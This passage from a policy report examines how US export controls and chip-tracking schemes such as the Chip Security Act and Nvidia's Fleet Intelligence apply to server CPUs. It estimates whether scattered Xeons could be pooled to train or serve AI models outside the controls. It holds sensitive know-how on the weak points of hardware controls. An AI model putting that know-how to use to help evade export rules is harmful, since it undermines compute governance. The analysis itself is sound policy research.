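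The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives one millisecond after the question comes from at most 100 kilometres away by fibre (own arithmetic). Network equipment and indirect routes add delay, so the chip may be much closer. Measurements from several landmarks narrow down the chip's location.

CSET puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the figure from another news outlet. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not neighbouring data centres from each other. The check also can't show who is using the chip, so it does little to address remote rental.

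Reporting duties and inspections cover some of what the signals miss. Under a reporting duty, a company must tell the authorities when a chip stops responding or shows signs of tampering. Inspectors can visit a site and compare the hardware with the register. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections are useful only if they are random or made at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are.

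### The Chip Security Act

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it, along with two other chip bills, to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act had not become law by that date, and the final text was not yet public. It probably will become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

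The bill's sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a full version for the defence bill in June. The Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that goes to a foreign country or changes hands there. The mechanism could be any of the following, or something else that Commerce considers reliable:

- audits or inventories at the approved site
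- regular statements from a US-headquartered or otherwise trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
- location checks through a landmark server

Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a register of locations and users and to demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain. Rehman thinks the register should be mandatory. The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches or physical changes to hardware for location checks, and it does not apply to chips in the United States.

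Whether a Xeon would be covered depends on two parts of Huizenga's definition. The first part lists export-control entries, including 3A090, 4A090 and the related .z entries, and adds "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". Under the first part alone, the Xeon 6980P would be covered if it belongs in 5A992.z, but probably not if Intel's mass-market code is correct.

The second part excludes microprocessors "such as central processing units", unless they are GPUs "or similar products". A Xeon would therefore most likely be outside the act, however BIS classifies it. Someone could argue that a CPU with a matrix engine is similar to a GPU, but the phrase better fits chips that combine CPU and GPU circuits. The exclusion applies to a "covered integrated circuit", however, while the duties apply to a "covered integrated circuit product". Read strictly, the exclusion would have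 no effect on the duties, but the drafters are unlikely to have intended that.

The exclusion also bears on the older dispute about whether 3A090 covers CPUs. A bill built on that entry would hardly need to exclude CPUs if the entry plainly left them out, so the exclusion suggests that 3A090 covers them. The evidence is modest, because drafters often exclude things just to be safe and Congress did not write the entry.

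Servers that contain both GPUs and Xeons would still be covered as whole machines, so Commerce would in effect track the CPUs in them.

The AI Overwatch Act, one of the other two chip bills, concerns export licences and sales bans, not tracking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 2 in January 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In June the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, offered an amendment that appears to be a version of this act. The amendment's text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, excludes CPUs in the same words. Eastland reports that the bills changed little in the final negotiations, so the exclusion has probably survived.

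Another bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, relies on people instead of hardware by giving whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that it has passed the Senate and gone to the House. The bill would work as well for CPUs as for GPUs, provided that the shipment broke a rule and the employee could tell, but even the export code for Xeons is in dispute.

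### What Nvidia has deployed

Chipmakers publicly doubted that tracking would work. In the Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia, a member of the group, seems to have been more confident in private. In an MIT Technology Review interview relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia staff saying "yeah, of course we can do this".

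Nvidia already had a suitable product in Fleet Intelligence, a service that was opt-in when the company first described it, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the service for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The company will also continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

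The service relies on an agent, a small program the operator installs on each GPU server. The GPU measures its firmware and configuration and signs the results with a certificate on the chip. A remote Nvidia service compares these measurements with the expected values and returns a pass or fail, daily or on demand. According to Nvidia, only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations support this signed check. Operators can monitor older Hopper chips such as the H100, but without it. The service estimates location from the delay to Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

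Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each has the capacity of 2.5 H100s, 100,000 GPUs amount to about 1% of the accelerator capacity chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025 (own calculation, using Epoch AI's total). Nvidia has given no start date for the new requirement and, according to Voltgrid News, hasn't said what happens to operators that refuse.

NVIDIA says the service also monitors CPUs, but its signed integrity check is for GPUs and its agent runs on GPU servers. It would not cover a data hall of Xeon servers without GPUs.

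### The same checks on CPUs

Intel and AMD shipped about 8.1 million server CPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 88,000 a day. They ship about as many server CPUs in just over a day as Fleet Intelligence has GPUs. Limiting a register to Xeons with AMX would help, but Intel ships about 100,000 of those every three or four days (own arithmetic).

An average AMX Xeon also has about a tenth of an H100's peak speed, so a CPU register needs about ten entries for every H100 equivalent. More entries mean more false alarms to investigate. The table compares two fleets with about the same peak speed, assuming that each year 1% of tracked chips stop responding for innocent reasons, such as a broken server or a new firewall, and that smugglers divert 0.1% (own arithmetic).

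| | AMX Xeons | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Chips tracked | 1,000,000 | 104,000 |
| Innocent alarms a year | 10,000 | 1,040 |
| Diverted chips a year | 1,000 | 104 |
| Computing power diverted (H100 equivalents) | 104 | 104 |

In either fleet, an inspector would get ten false alarms for each real one. But the authorities would have to investigate 11,000 Xeon cases to find as much computing power as they would find in 1,144 H100 cases.

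CPU makers also know less about who ends up with their products. Nvidia can make a software tool a condition of sale because neoclouds depend on the company for chips. Intel and AMD sell many of their chips through distributors and server makers, which sell machines to hospitals, banks, universities and small hosting companies. There is no public count of these owners. The largest cloud companies are easier to track because they buy in bulk and need good inventories for their own purposes. Regular statements from them would be the cheapest form of tracking for CPUs, but would cover only the owners who are already easiest to find.

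Chips become harder to track as they age. Given the average service life of about four years estimated earlier, the roughly 3 million AMX Xeons sold in 2023 will reach the usual replacement age in 2027, followed by about 7 million sold in 2024 and 9 million sold in 2025. Some will be scrapped, and others will go to second-hand dealers, who can sell processors separately from servers. Huizenga's text applies to re-exports and to transfers within a foreign country, so without the exclusion for CPUs, a used-server dealer in Germany might need a security mechanism for every covered Xeon it resold. Any such scheme would also have to cover chips that left the factory before it existed, including the roughly 27 million with AMX that already have.

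Location checks are useful when a chip is somewhere it isn't allowed to be. If Intel's classification of the 6980P is right, a buyer in Shanghai can get this CPU without a licence under the AI chip controls, so a signal from Shanghai wouldn't be evidence of a violation. Tracking would then mainly catch shipments to embargoed countries and restricted customers.

An inspector cannot tell by looking at a CPU server whether it is running AI, and a busy database can draw as much power as a language model. Recent Xeons have a hardware counter for the cycles in which AMX, their matrix engine, is busy, and operating systems can control which programs use it. But a high count may come from a recommender system or image recognition, and a low count doesn't rule out a language model, because generating text for a single user hardly needs the matrix engine. Collecting the counts would also require the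 operator's cooperation and access to data about its customers.

### Attestation in server CPUs

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its own hardware and software. Server CPUs have supported it for years, mainly because cloud customers want proof that the provider cannot read their data. Intel's version, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's, SEV-SNP, both run a customer's virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) in encrypted memory.

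When such a virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads. The processor then puts the fingerprint in a report with the firmware version and a value chosen by the verifier. The report is signed with a key whose certificate leads back to Intel or AMD. The verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one.

A valid attestation report proves that a genuine processor with known firmware started particular software, but not where the processor is or who owns it. It may also reveal little about use, since a standard Linux system can have the same fingerprint at startup whether the customer goes on to run a payroll program or a language model. To prove more, the customer would have to start a system that can run only approved programs. That might suit a company that wants to show it isn't training a model, but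 it isn't practical for ordinary customers.

In principle, the same keys could support location checks. A landmark could verify the virtual machine's report, then time a series of quick signed replies from it. No CPU maker appears to offer this for export compliance, and coverage would be incomplete. AMD introduced SEV-SNP in 2021, but Intel offered TDX on Sapphire Rapids only to selected cloud providers and made it widely available with the next generation. Owners also have to turn these features on, and most have no reason to.

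TDX and SEV-SNP could even make monitoring harder. A regulator would usually ask the operator what its customers are doing, but these technologies protect customers' data from the operator. The operator can see that a protected virtual machine is busy but can't read its memory to find out why.

Intel's Boot Guard and AMD's Platform Secure Boot use firmware keys to prevent a server from starting unless the right company has signed its firmware. Some server makers use the AMD feature to tie a processor permanently to their own brand of motherboard. This has annoyed buyers of used processors, but it shows that a CPU maker can build lasting restrictions into a mass-market chip. The keys can confirm who approved the firmware, but not where the server is or what it does.

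### Feature licensing through Intel On Demand

Intel On Demand comes closest to a system for controlling a single CPU feature. Intel introduced it with Sapphire Rapids in 2023 and offered it on selected models. A customer bought a licence for a feature that was built into the chip but switched off. Intel issued a signed file for that processor, the customer's software loaded it, and the feature became available after a restart.

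Intel's On Demand programme does not appear to have ever covered AMX. At launch, it offered four accelerators (for compression and encryption, moving data, analysing data in memory, and distributing work among cores) and more memory for SGX, an older form of protected computing. Buyers of Sapphire Rapids got AMX without a licence. Intel appears to have since wound the programme down.

On Demand still shows that it is technically realistic to sell a Xeon with AMX off and unlock it for approved buyers. A licence file would prove that Intel had approved the feature on a particular chip, but not who has the chip now, since the licence would normally stay with the processor when the owner sells it. The system also offers no obvious way to lock AMX on chips already sold without a licence requirement.

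| Mechanism | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed reply with a measured delay | A device with a certain key is within some distance of the landmark | Who owns or uses it |
| TDX or SEV-SNP report | A genuine processor started certain software | Location, owner, or later use of general-purpose software |
| Firmware keys | An approved company signed the firmware | Location, owner or use |
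| On Demand licence | Intel unlocked a feature on a certain chip | Who has the chip now, and whether it runs AI |
| AMX activity counter | The matrix engine was busy | Which program used it |

### Buildings, power and networks

Tracking individual CPUs is arguably unnecessary, because any use large enough to worry about is visible in other ways. The 20,400 Xeon 6980Ps in the earlier example of a 10²⁵-operation training run would draw about 10 megawatts and need a fast network. The electricity company would know about the power demand, and suppliers would know about the order for processors and network equipment. Watching a few hundred large sites and orders is far easier than following tens of millions of chips.

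This argument mostly holds for training. Because CPU sites look alike from outside, power use can identify sites to ask about but can't show what they are used for. Fast links between thousands of servers are better evidence, because ordinary business software rarely needs them.

The argument is much weaker for inference, which an operator can spread over existing sites. A small model fits on one server, and each server can answer requests without exchanging data with the others. At the speed estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 servers with two average AMX Xeons each would generate about 240 billion tokens a day. If the operator spread them over 100 sites and each server drew a kilowatt, the load at each site would be 100 kilowatts (own arithmetic). The servers would use much of that power for other work anyway, so the operator would not need new buildings or grid connections.

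Chip tracking would not reveal whether these processors were being used for AI. The servers would be where the register listed them, their replies to location checks would arrive on time, and an inspector would find the right number of processors. The useful records would be the operator's, such as those showing who rented the servers, how busy they were and what traffic they sent. Most of these records already exist and require no change to the chips, but collecting them from every company with a few hundred Xeons would mean monitoring a large part of the ordinary economy.

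## Judging whether scattered CPUs could undermine compute governance

Server CPUs sit in thousands of ordinary data centres, and few rules on AI compute clearly count them. Some writers think scattered hardware threatens compute governance in general. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) claims that training on consumer machines undermines the concentration of compute that governance relies on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that frontier training could become physically undetectable within a decade if distributed training keeps growing.

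Applied to CPUs, the argument has four steps:

- The capacity exists.
- Someone can pool it.
- The pool is large enough for something that a rule aims to prevent.
- Nobody in a position to stop it notices.

All four conditions have to hold for the same use of the CPUs. They don't all hold for training a frontier model, and they come closest to holding for serving a small open model (one whose weights anyone can download).

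| | Training a frontier model | Fine-tuning an open model | Serving an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity exists | On paper | Yes | Yes, for small models |
| Someone can pool it | Not at this scale so far | Often unnecessary | Easily |
| Enough for something a rule aims to prevent | Yes, if it worked | Rarely | Mainly under US policy on China |
| Nobody notices | Unlikely | Likely | Likely |

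### What pooling costs

After every step of ordinary data-parallel training, the machines must average their gradients, the adjustments each has calculated for its copy of the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that gradients are about as large as the weights, and that the usual averaging method sends roughly twice that much data over each machine's link. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 16-bit gradients, that is 32 gigabytes per step (own arithmetic).

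Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates training times at 60 megabits a second, a typical home upload speed. A single update of a model the size of DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion parameters, would take about 8 days, and the whole training run about 5,000 years.

DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, reduces traffic between machines by synchronising rarely. Each machine trains alone for many steps, then sends only the difference between its old and new weights. The machines average these differences and treat the average as one large gradient. According to Epoch AI, they can train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. But the loss grows with the number of machines. Going from one machine to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and Epoch AI naively extrapolates that 10,000 machines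 would need six times as much arithmetic as a centralised run.

DiLoCo lowers the total traffic but not the peak, because all the data still moves at once. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the weights in fragments while training continues. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also lets groups of chips train out of sync, so a failure in one group doesn't stop the others. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, 16 such groups kept 86% of the cluster doing useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could shrink to exclude failed chips.

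Other methods shrink the messages. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, kept only 64 of every 4,096 values and stored each in 2 bits, which made the messages 146 times smaller. Avraham and colleagues instead split a model's layers among machines, so no machine had to hold a whole copy, and compressed the data passing between them about a hundredfold.

### The largest runs over the internet

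The operation counts below use the rule of 6 operations per parameter per token (own arithmetic).

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Hardware | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 112 H100s in 14 nodes | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Machines of approved contributors | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight B200s | 4.8 × 10²³ |
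| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 330 nodes, mostly consumer GPUs | 2.6 × 10²² |

Covenant-72B is the largest of these known to have finished. It scored 67.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. That is slightly above Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a normal data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model people would have enjoyed using in 2023 or 2024. Consilience scored 24.2 on the same test, about what guessing would score, so size alone is a poor guide to what these runs achieve. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports plans for a far larger run on Covenant's network, but a company blog post about plans is weak evidence.

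None of these runs seems to have used CPUs for the training arithmetic. Machines without a GPU could join Pluralis-8B, but only to choose batches of text and route them to the machines that did the arithmetic.

### An example with ordinary links

Suppose 1,000 servers, each with two average AMX Xeons, train a model with 8 billion parameters over 100-megabit-per-second links. At 15% of its 16-bit peak, each server performs about 31 trillion operations a second. It takes each server 6 seconds to process 4,000 tokens and 43 minutes to send 32 gigabytes. All figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

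| Synchronisation | Computing between exchanges | Exchange | Time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 6 seconds | 43 minutes | 0.2% |
| Every 500 steps | 52 minutes | 43 minutes | 55% |
| Every 500 steps, with 4-bit messages | 52 minutes | 11 minutes | 83% |

With the last method, the servers would process 500 billion tokens in about 11 days. Epoch AI's extrapolation implies that 1,000 separate copies need nearly four times as much arithmetic, which would lengthen the run to about six weeks. That estimate is very uncertain because the extrapolation starts from a comparison of one node with eight.

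The compression used for Covenant-72B would not help much here. Each participant downloads a message from every other participant, which is manageable with 20 participants. With 1,000 servers, each would have to download about 220 gigabytes per exchange, which would take nearly five hours.

Lidin and colleagues' timings also look too fast. They report exchanges of 70 seconds with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second. At their compression ratio, each contributor uploads about 2 gigabytes, which would take 143 seconds at that speed, so the links were probably faster than stated.

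Bandwidth is arguably a smaller problem for server CPUs than for home GPUs, since data centres usually have better connections than houses. So CPUs can probably be pooled for training at a modest scale. But training the model in this example would take 2.4 × 10²² operations, about 1/400 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Training a frontier model

Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Multiplying Covenant-72B's training compute by 1,000 gives roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations for a frontier model.

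Reaching this in 90 days would take about 4.2 million servers with two average AMX Xeons each, or about a third of all AMX servers in service, if half of each server's capacity were idle and the software reached 15% of peak performance. If pooling the servers required six times as much computation, the run would need 25 million servers, about twice as many as exist (own calculation).

Memory is another obstacle. At 16 bytes per parameter, training a dense model with 290 billion parameters takes about 4.6 terabytes, so each copy would have to span several servers that exchange data constantly. Avraham and colleagues showed that a model split this way can be trained over the internet, but their model was about one-thirtieth of that size.

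The compute used to train AI models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. Epoch AI calculates that internet training would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts that they will because someone has to assemble the hardware. Based on past volunteer computing and investment in Bitcoin mining, it thinks today's networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, but it still doesn't expect them to catch up with frontier training this decade.

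A pool of millions of servers would also be hard to keep secret, because the organiser would have to persuade or pay thousands of companies, whose staff would know about it. A large cloud company could use its own servers without asking anyone, but then one company would own all the compute. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call training "distributed" when one organisation coordinates several sites, and "decentralised" when a community contributes the hardware and nobody is in charge. Distributed training already works well. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96% of the speed of a single site. But regulators would still have a known company and a few large buildings to watch.

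### Fine-tuning and further training

Fine-tuning takes so little compute that pooling is often unnecessary. One server with two average AMX Xeons could fine-tune a model with 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens in under two days. Turning Covenant-72B into a chat model took 14.8 billion tokens, or about 6.4 × 10²¹ operations, little more than 1% of the compute used in its original training. A hundred such servers in one building could do the same fine-tuning in about 24 days (own arithmetic, at 15% utilisation).

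Hardly anyone would notice a job of this size, but few compute rules are designed to prevent it. The chat training used about 1/1,600 as many operations as the EU threshold. Someone can already fine-tune an open model for a harmful purpose on a few GPUs, so CPUs add to the hardware available for this but don't create a new gap in the rules.

Reinforcement learning could give scattered CPUs a larger role because much of its work can be split among machines that run independently. In this kind of further training, a model generates many attempts at a problem, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely. Separate machines can generate the attempts. INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI describes as the largest decentralised run of this kind, involved more than 800 nodes, and generating attempts used four times as much compute as training.

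CPUs could write the attempts, but slowly. INTELLECT-2 started from a model with 32 billion parameters. With that model stored at 8 bits per weight, a server with two average Xeons could write at most about 19 tokens a second for one attempt, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens would take at least about 9 minutes. Sending the server a fresh copy of the weights would take 43 minutes at 100 megabits a second (own arithmetic). Training can use attempts from a slightly outdated model, usually 2 to 5 updates old, so this delay is tolerable only if updates are infrequent.

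### Serving an open model

Inference needs very little coordination, because a server that holds the whole model can process prompts alone and only text has to cross the network. At the speeds estimated earlier for Llama 3.1 8B, prompts and answers total less than 10 kilobytes a second per server, which almost any connection can carry. The 240 billion tokens a day estimated earlier for 10,000 servers would give 24 million users 10,000 tokens each per day (own arithmetic).

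The best-known precedent for pooling on this scale is Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move. In *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues (2021) report that it grew from about 30,000 active devices to over a million in less than three months in 2020. They conservatively estimate its peak performance at 1.01 exaFLOPS, five times that of the fastest conventional supercomputer at the time.

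Kryś and colleagues estimate that even in this project, which had about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million CPU cores, the GPUs supplied about 94% of the speed. The CPUs' 6% nominally equals the 16-bit peak of about 600 average Xeons with AMX (own arithmetic, ignoring differences in number format). Now that CPUs can have matrix engines, the old CPU totals are a poor guide to how fast a new pool could be.

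Folding@home's workload was also unusually easy to divide. Each machine received an independent piece of simulation, worked on it for tens of minutes to a few days, and contacted the project's servers only at the beginning and end. Inference is much closer to this kind of workload than training a model from scratch, where each step depends on the other machines' results from the previous step.

Commercial pools without GPUs also exist. Acurast, for example, pools smartphones to run jobs that include some AI inference. A co-founder claims that its roughly 40,000 daily active phones match about 2,340 high-end servers, based on a comparison with an Asus server built for AI and high-performance computing (Comben, 2026, *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?*).

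Scattered CPUs can serve small models to very many people, but nearly all of these machines lack the memory to run the most capable open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Standard's *ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*. Even at 4 bits per weight, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, which would barely fit in the 1,536-gigabyte machine that Intel used for its DeepSeek tests and would not fit in most servers.

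Whether scattered CPUs undermine compute governance depends on the rule. The EU and US state laws that count training operations don't restrict running an open model, so using CPUs to run one doesn't undermine them. US export controls have a broader aim. CSET quotes BIS as being concerned about China's "development and deployment" of AI, so a large supply of uncontrolled CPUs weakens the policy.

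CPUs also weaken the more general argument that governments can still intervene at the data centre after a model's weights are released. Kryś and colleagues point out that releasing the weights doesn't let everyone run the model at scale, because serving many users takes specialised compute that most people can't afford. But ordinary servers are enough for models with around 8 billion parameters, and tracking the processors would not reveal this use.

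### The case that CPU compute stays marginal

Accelerators are so much faster than CPUs that anyone serious about AI may not bother with CPUs. *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Nvidia's GB300 accelerators sustained 1,060 trillion operations a second each while training a model on 12,288 of them. A Xeon 6980P's theoretical 16-bit peak is less than half that speed. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* puts the Colossus 2 data centre at 440,000 GB300s and 110,000 older GB200s. If all 550,000 ran at the speed Nvidia reported, they would perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about ten days (own arithmetic).

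Better methods for slow network links don't close this gap. Kryś and colleagues argue that these methods change how developers can use compute but not how much they need, and that the largest companies can adopt any improvement too. For these reasons, the researchers expect export controls to stay relevant.

Developers outside the large companies also prefer GPUs. *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) describes an open training run on GPU time donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model has 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion training tokens, so the run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, five times as many as Covenant-72B. Finishing it in 90 days would take about 21,000 half-idle AMX servers, before any loss from pooling (own arithmetic), and recruiting their owners would be harder than finding one donor.

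This is a strong case against CPU-only training. It says less about serving small models on machines that someone has already paid for.

### Freeing accelerators for training

CPUs could also affect frontier training indirectly. CSET argues that if Chinese companies run their finished models on CPUs, they can use their limited supply of AI chips to develop new models. Alibaba Cloud already advertises Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for inference. This approach would not require pooling CPUs over the internet, and the AI chips could stay in their existing clusters.

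Buying new CPUs for this purpose makes little sense for anyone who can get accelerators. Scaling Lenovo's MLPerf result gives about 580 tokens a second for a Xeon 6980P running Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the 18,370 that Nvidia reports for one of its newer GPUs, so matching that GPU would take about 32 Xeons. If a B300 is at least as fast as that GPU and costs about five times as much as a top Xeon, the buyer would pay over six times as much for the Xeons as for a B300 and use 10 to 15 times the power (own arithmetic).

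The calculation is different for idle Xeons. About 35 average AMX Xeons would replace one H100 on this test. At the 4 million tokens per kilowatt-hour that Lenovo measured on a 32-core server, they would use about 4.5 kilowatt-hours for each hour of H100 work, which costs 45 cents at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The owner gains if an hour of H100 time is worth more than that, as it surely is to a company that can't buy enough H100s.

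The effect could be large. If China has 27% of the usable AMX capacity, matching its share of Intel's 2023 revenue, that capacity could take over the work of about 40,000 H100s, measured by benchmark speed. At 40% utilisation, the freed H100s could perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and a tenth of them would exceed 10²⁵ operations (own arithmetic).

That estimate is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. It assumes that the same companies own the idle Xeons and the busy accelerators, or that the owners can trade with each other. It also assumes that 40,000 H100s' worth of accelerators now run models small enough for a CPU, and that these accelerators have the fast networks training needs. A company that serves a trillion-parameter model could free very few of its accelerators. Moving inference to CPUs would also help China less if it received more accelerators, and since January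 2026 BIS has been willing to consider licences for chips as fast as Nvidia's H200.

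## Forecasting which CPUs will cross the limits

The US limits on AI chips cover few CPUs so far, but CSET expects the share to rise as manufacturing improves and designers speed up matrix operations to meet demand for AI. We can forecast the share by forecasting each factor of total processing performance (TPP) separately. Core counts grow with each new manufacturing process, while clock speeds hardly change. The number of operations each core performs per cycle can stay the same for years and then jump, as it did in 2023, when AMX multiplied Intel's rate by eight. The TPP figures and forecasts below are our own calculations.

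### The Xeon flagships since 2023

| Date | Top processor | Cores | TPP at base clock | TPP at all-core turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Xeon 8480+ | 56 | 1,835 | 2,752 |
| December 2023 | Xeon 8592+ | 64 | 1,992 | 3,041 |
| September 2024 | Xeon 6980P | 128 | 4,194 | 6,711 |
| December 2026 | Xeon 6980P, not yet replaced | 128 | 4,194 | 6,711 |

(The first generation also included a 60-core model, with a slightly higher TPP than the 8480+ at the same clock.)

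TPP grew 2.3-fold at base clock and 2.4-fold at all-core turbo. Nearly all of the growth came from the extra cores, because the rate per core stayed the same and the all-core turbo rose only 7%.

Three chips are too few for a trend line. Growth was 64 to 71% a year up to the launch of the 6980P, but about 25% a year when measured up to December 2026, because Intel has not released a faster performance-core Xeon since that launch. The specifications of announced chips are a better guide than either rate.

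### Crossing points with today's matrix engine

The table shows how many cores a CPU needs to reach each limit. The last column is the TPP at which BIS stops offering case-by-case review for licences to China.

| Clock and engine | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,800 | 21,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 GHz, AMX | 49 | 74 | 147 | 641 |
| 2.5 GHz, AMX | 40 | 59 | 118 | 513 |
| 3.0 GHz, AMX | 33 | 49 | 98 | 428 |
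| 3.0 GHz, AVX-512 only | 261 | 391 | 782 | 3,418 |

A chip with 192 AMX cores passes the 4,800 limit at any clock above about 1.53 gigahertz. All three Xeons above have base clocks of at least 1.9 gigahertz, so a 192-core chip with a similar base clock would pass the limit whether BIS uses the base clock or all-core turbo.

The dispute over which clock speed to use also affects smaller chips. Any AMX processor with 92 to 146 cores, a base clock of 2.0 gigahertz and an all-core turbo of 3.2 gigahertz is below 4,800 at the base clock and above it at the turbo clock. At the same speeds, chips with 46 to 73 cores are below 2,400 at base and above it at turbo, and these chips are much closer to what ordinary companies buy.

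### Intel Diamond Rapids

Diamond Rapids, Intel's next performance-core Xeon, will have up to 256 cores and an "enhanced" AMX, according to Intel (2026). The company plans to launch it in 2027, and ServeTheHome's *Intel Diamond Rapids the 2027 Intel Xeon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) expects the launch in the second half of the year. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Xeon 7 ‘Diamond Rapids’ CPUs officially launching in 2027* had earlier reported only 50% more cores than Xeon 6, which would be 192. ServeTheHome suspects that Intel raised the number to match AMD.

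Intel has not announced clock speeds. At an assumed 2.0 gigahertz and today's AMX rate, 256 cores give a TPP of about 8,400. The chip would stay below 4,800 only if it ran under about 1.14 gigahertz, which is very unlikely. AMD lists a base clock of 2.55 gigahertz for its EPYC 9996, which also has 256 cores.

The meaning of "enhanced" is less clear. TechRadar reported support for two more number formats, FP8 and TF32, but new formats don't necessarily raise TPP. FP8 numbers are as long as INT8 numbers, so TPP stays the same if the core processes both at the same rate. TF32 numbers take up 32 bits in memory, but even if BIS counted all 32, processing them at half the BF16 rate would leave TPP unchanged. If Intel instead doubled the operations per cycle in an existing format, the same 256 cores would reach a TPP of about 16,800 at 2.0 gigahertz and pass 21,000 at just over 2.5 gigahertz.

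Ludloff (2026), in *x86 AMX/ACE with >8 tiles*, told Linux developers that someone had asked him to document matrix hardware with 16 or 32 tile registers, designed for extra performance. This is a weak hint of larger engines. Adding tiles doesn't raise TPP, because tiles store numbers and don't multiply them, but a faster multiplier would need somewhere to keep its data.

A leaker cited in Tom's Hardware's *Intel's upcoming Xeon 7 'Diamond Rapids' server CPUs reportedly delayed to 2027* says that a 512-core chip will follow the 256-core version by a few months. Intel has not confirmed the 512-core chip. If it used today's AMX and ran at 2.5 gigahertz, it would have a TPP of 20,972, almost exactly at the ceiling for China licences.

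### AMD before and after ACE

AMD's current server CPUs have no matrix engine, but they have so many cores that the vector units alone come close to the lowest limit, a TPP of 1,600. At 256 INT8 operations per core per cycle, the EPYC 9996 has a TPP of about 1,337 at base clock and reaches 1,600 at 3.05 gigahertz. AMD lists a maximum boost of 4.1 gigahertz for this chip but no all-core figure. For the older EPYC 9965, AMD gives an all-core boost of 3.35 gigahertz, 91% of the maximum. The same ratio would put the 9996 at about 3.7 gigahertz and a TPP of about 1,950.

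The larger change will come with ACE, the matrix instructions that AMD and Intel have agreed on. AMD's roadmap (2026) lists ACE as a feature of Zen 7, the core design in the "Florence" generation of EPYC processors due in 2028. According to TechSpot, these will be AMD's first processors with ACE. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* notes that ACE is incompatible with AMX and that Intel's schedule for ACE is unclear.

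The ACE specification doesn't determine a chip's TPP. In INT8, one ACE instruction adds four products to each cell of a 16-by-16 grid, which makes 2,048 operations. A core that starts one such instruction every cycle would match AMX. But the designer may also build a core that calculates one row of the grid at a time and takes 16 cycles, which gives 128 operations per cycle, no faster than an ordinary vector unit. AMD and Intel claim a 16-fold gain over vector instructions, but as Wccftech describes it, that figure compares single operations with the same number of input vectors, so it would hold for either design.

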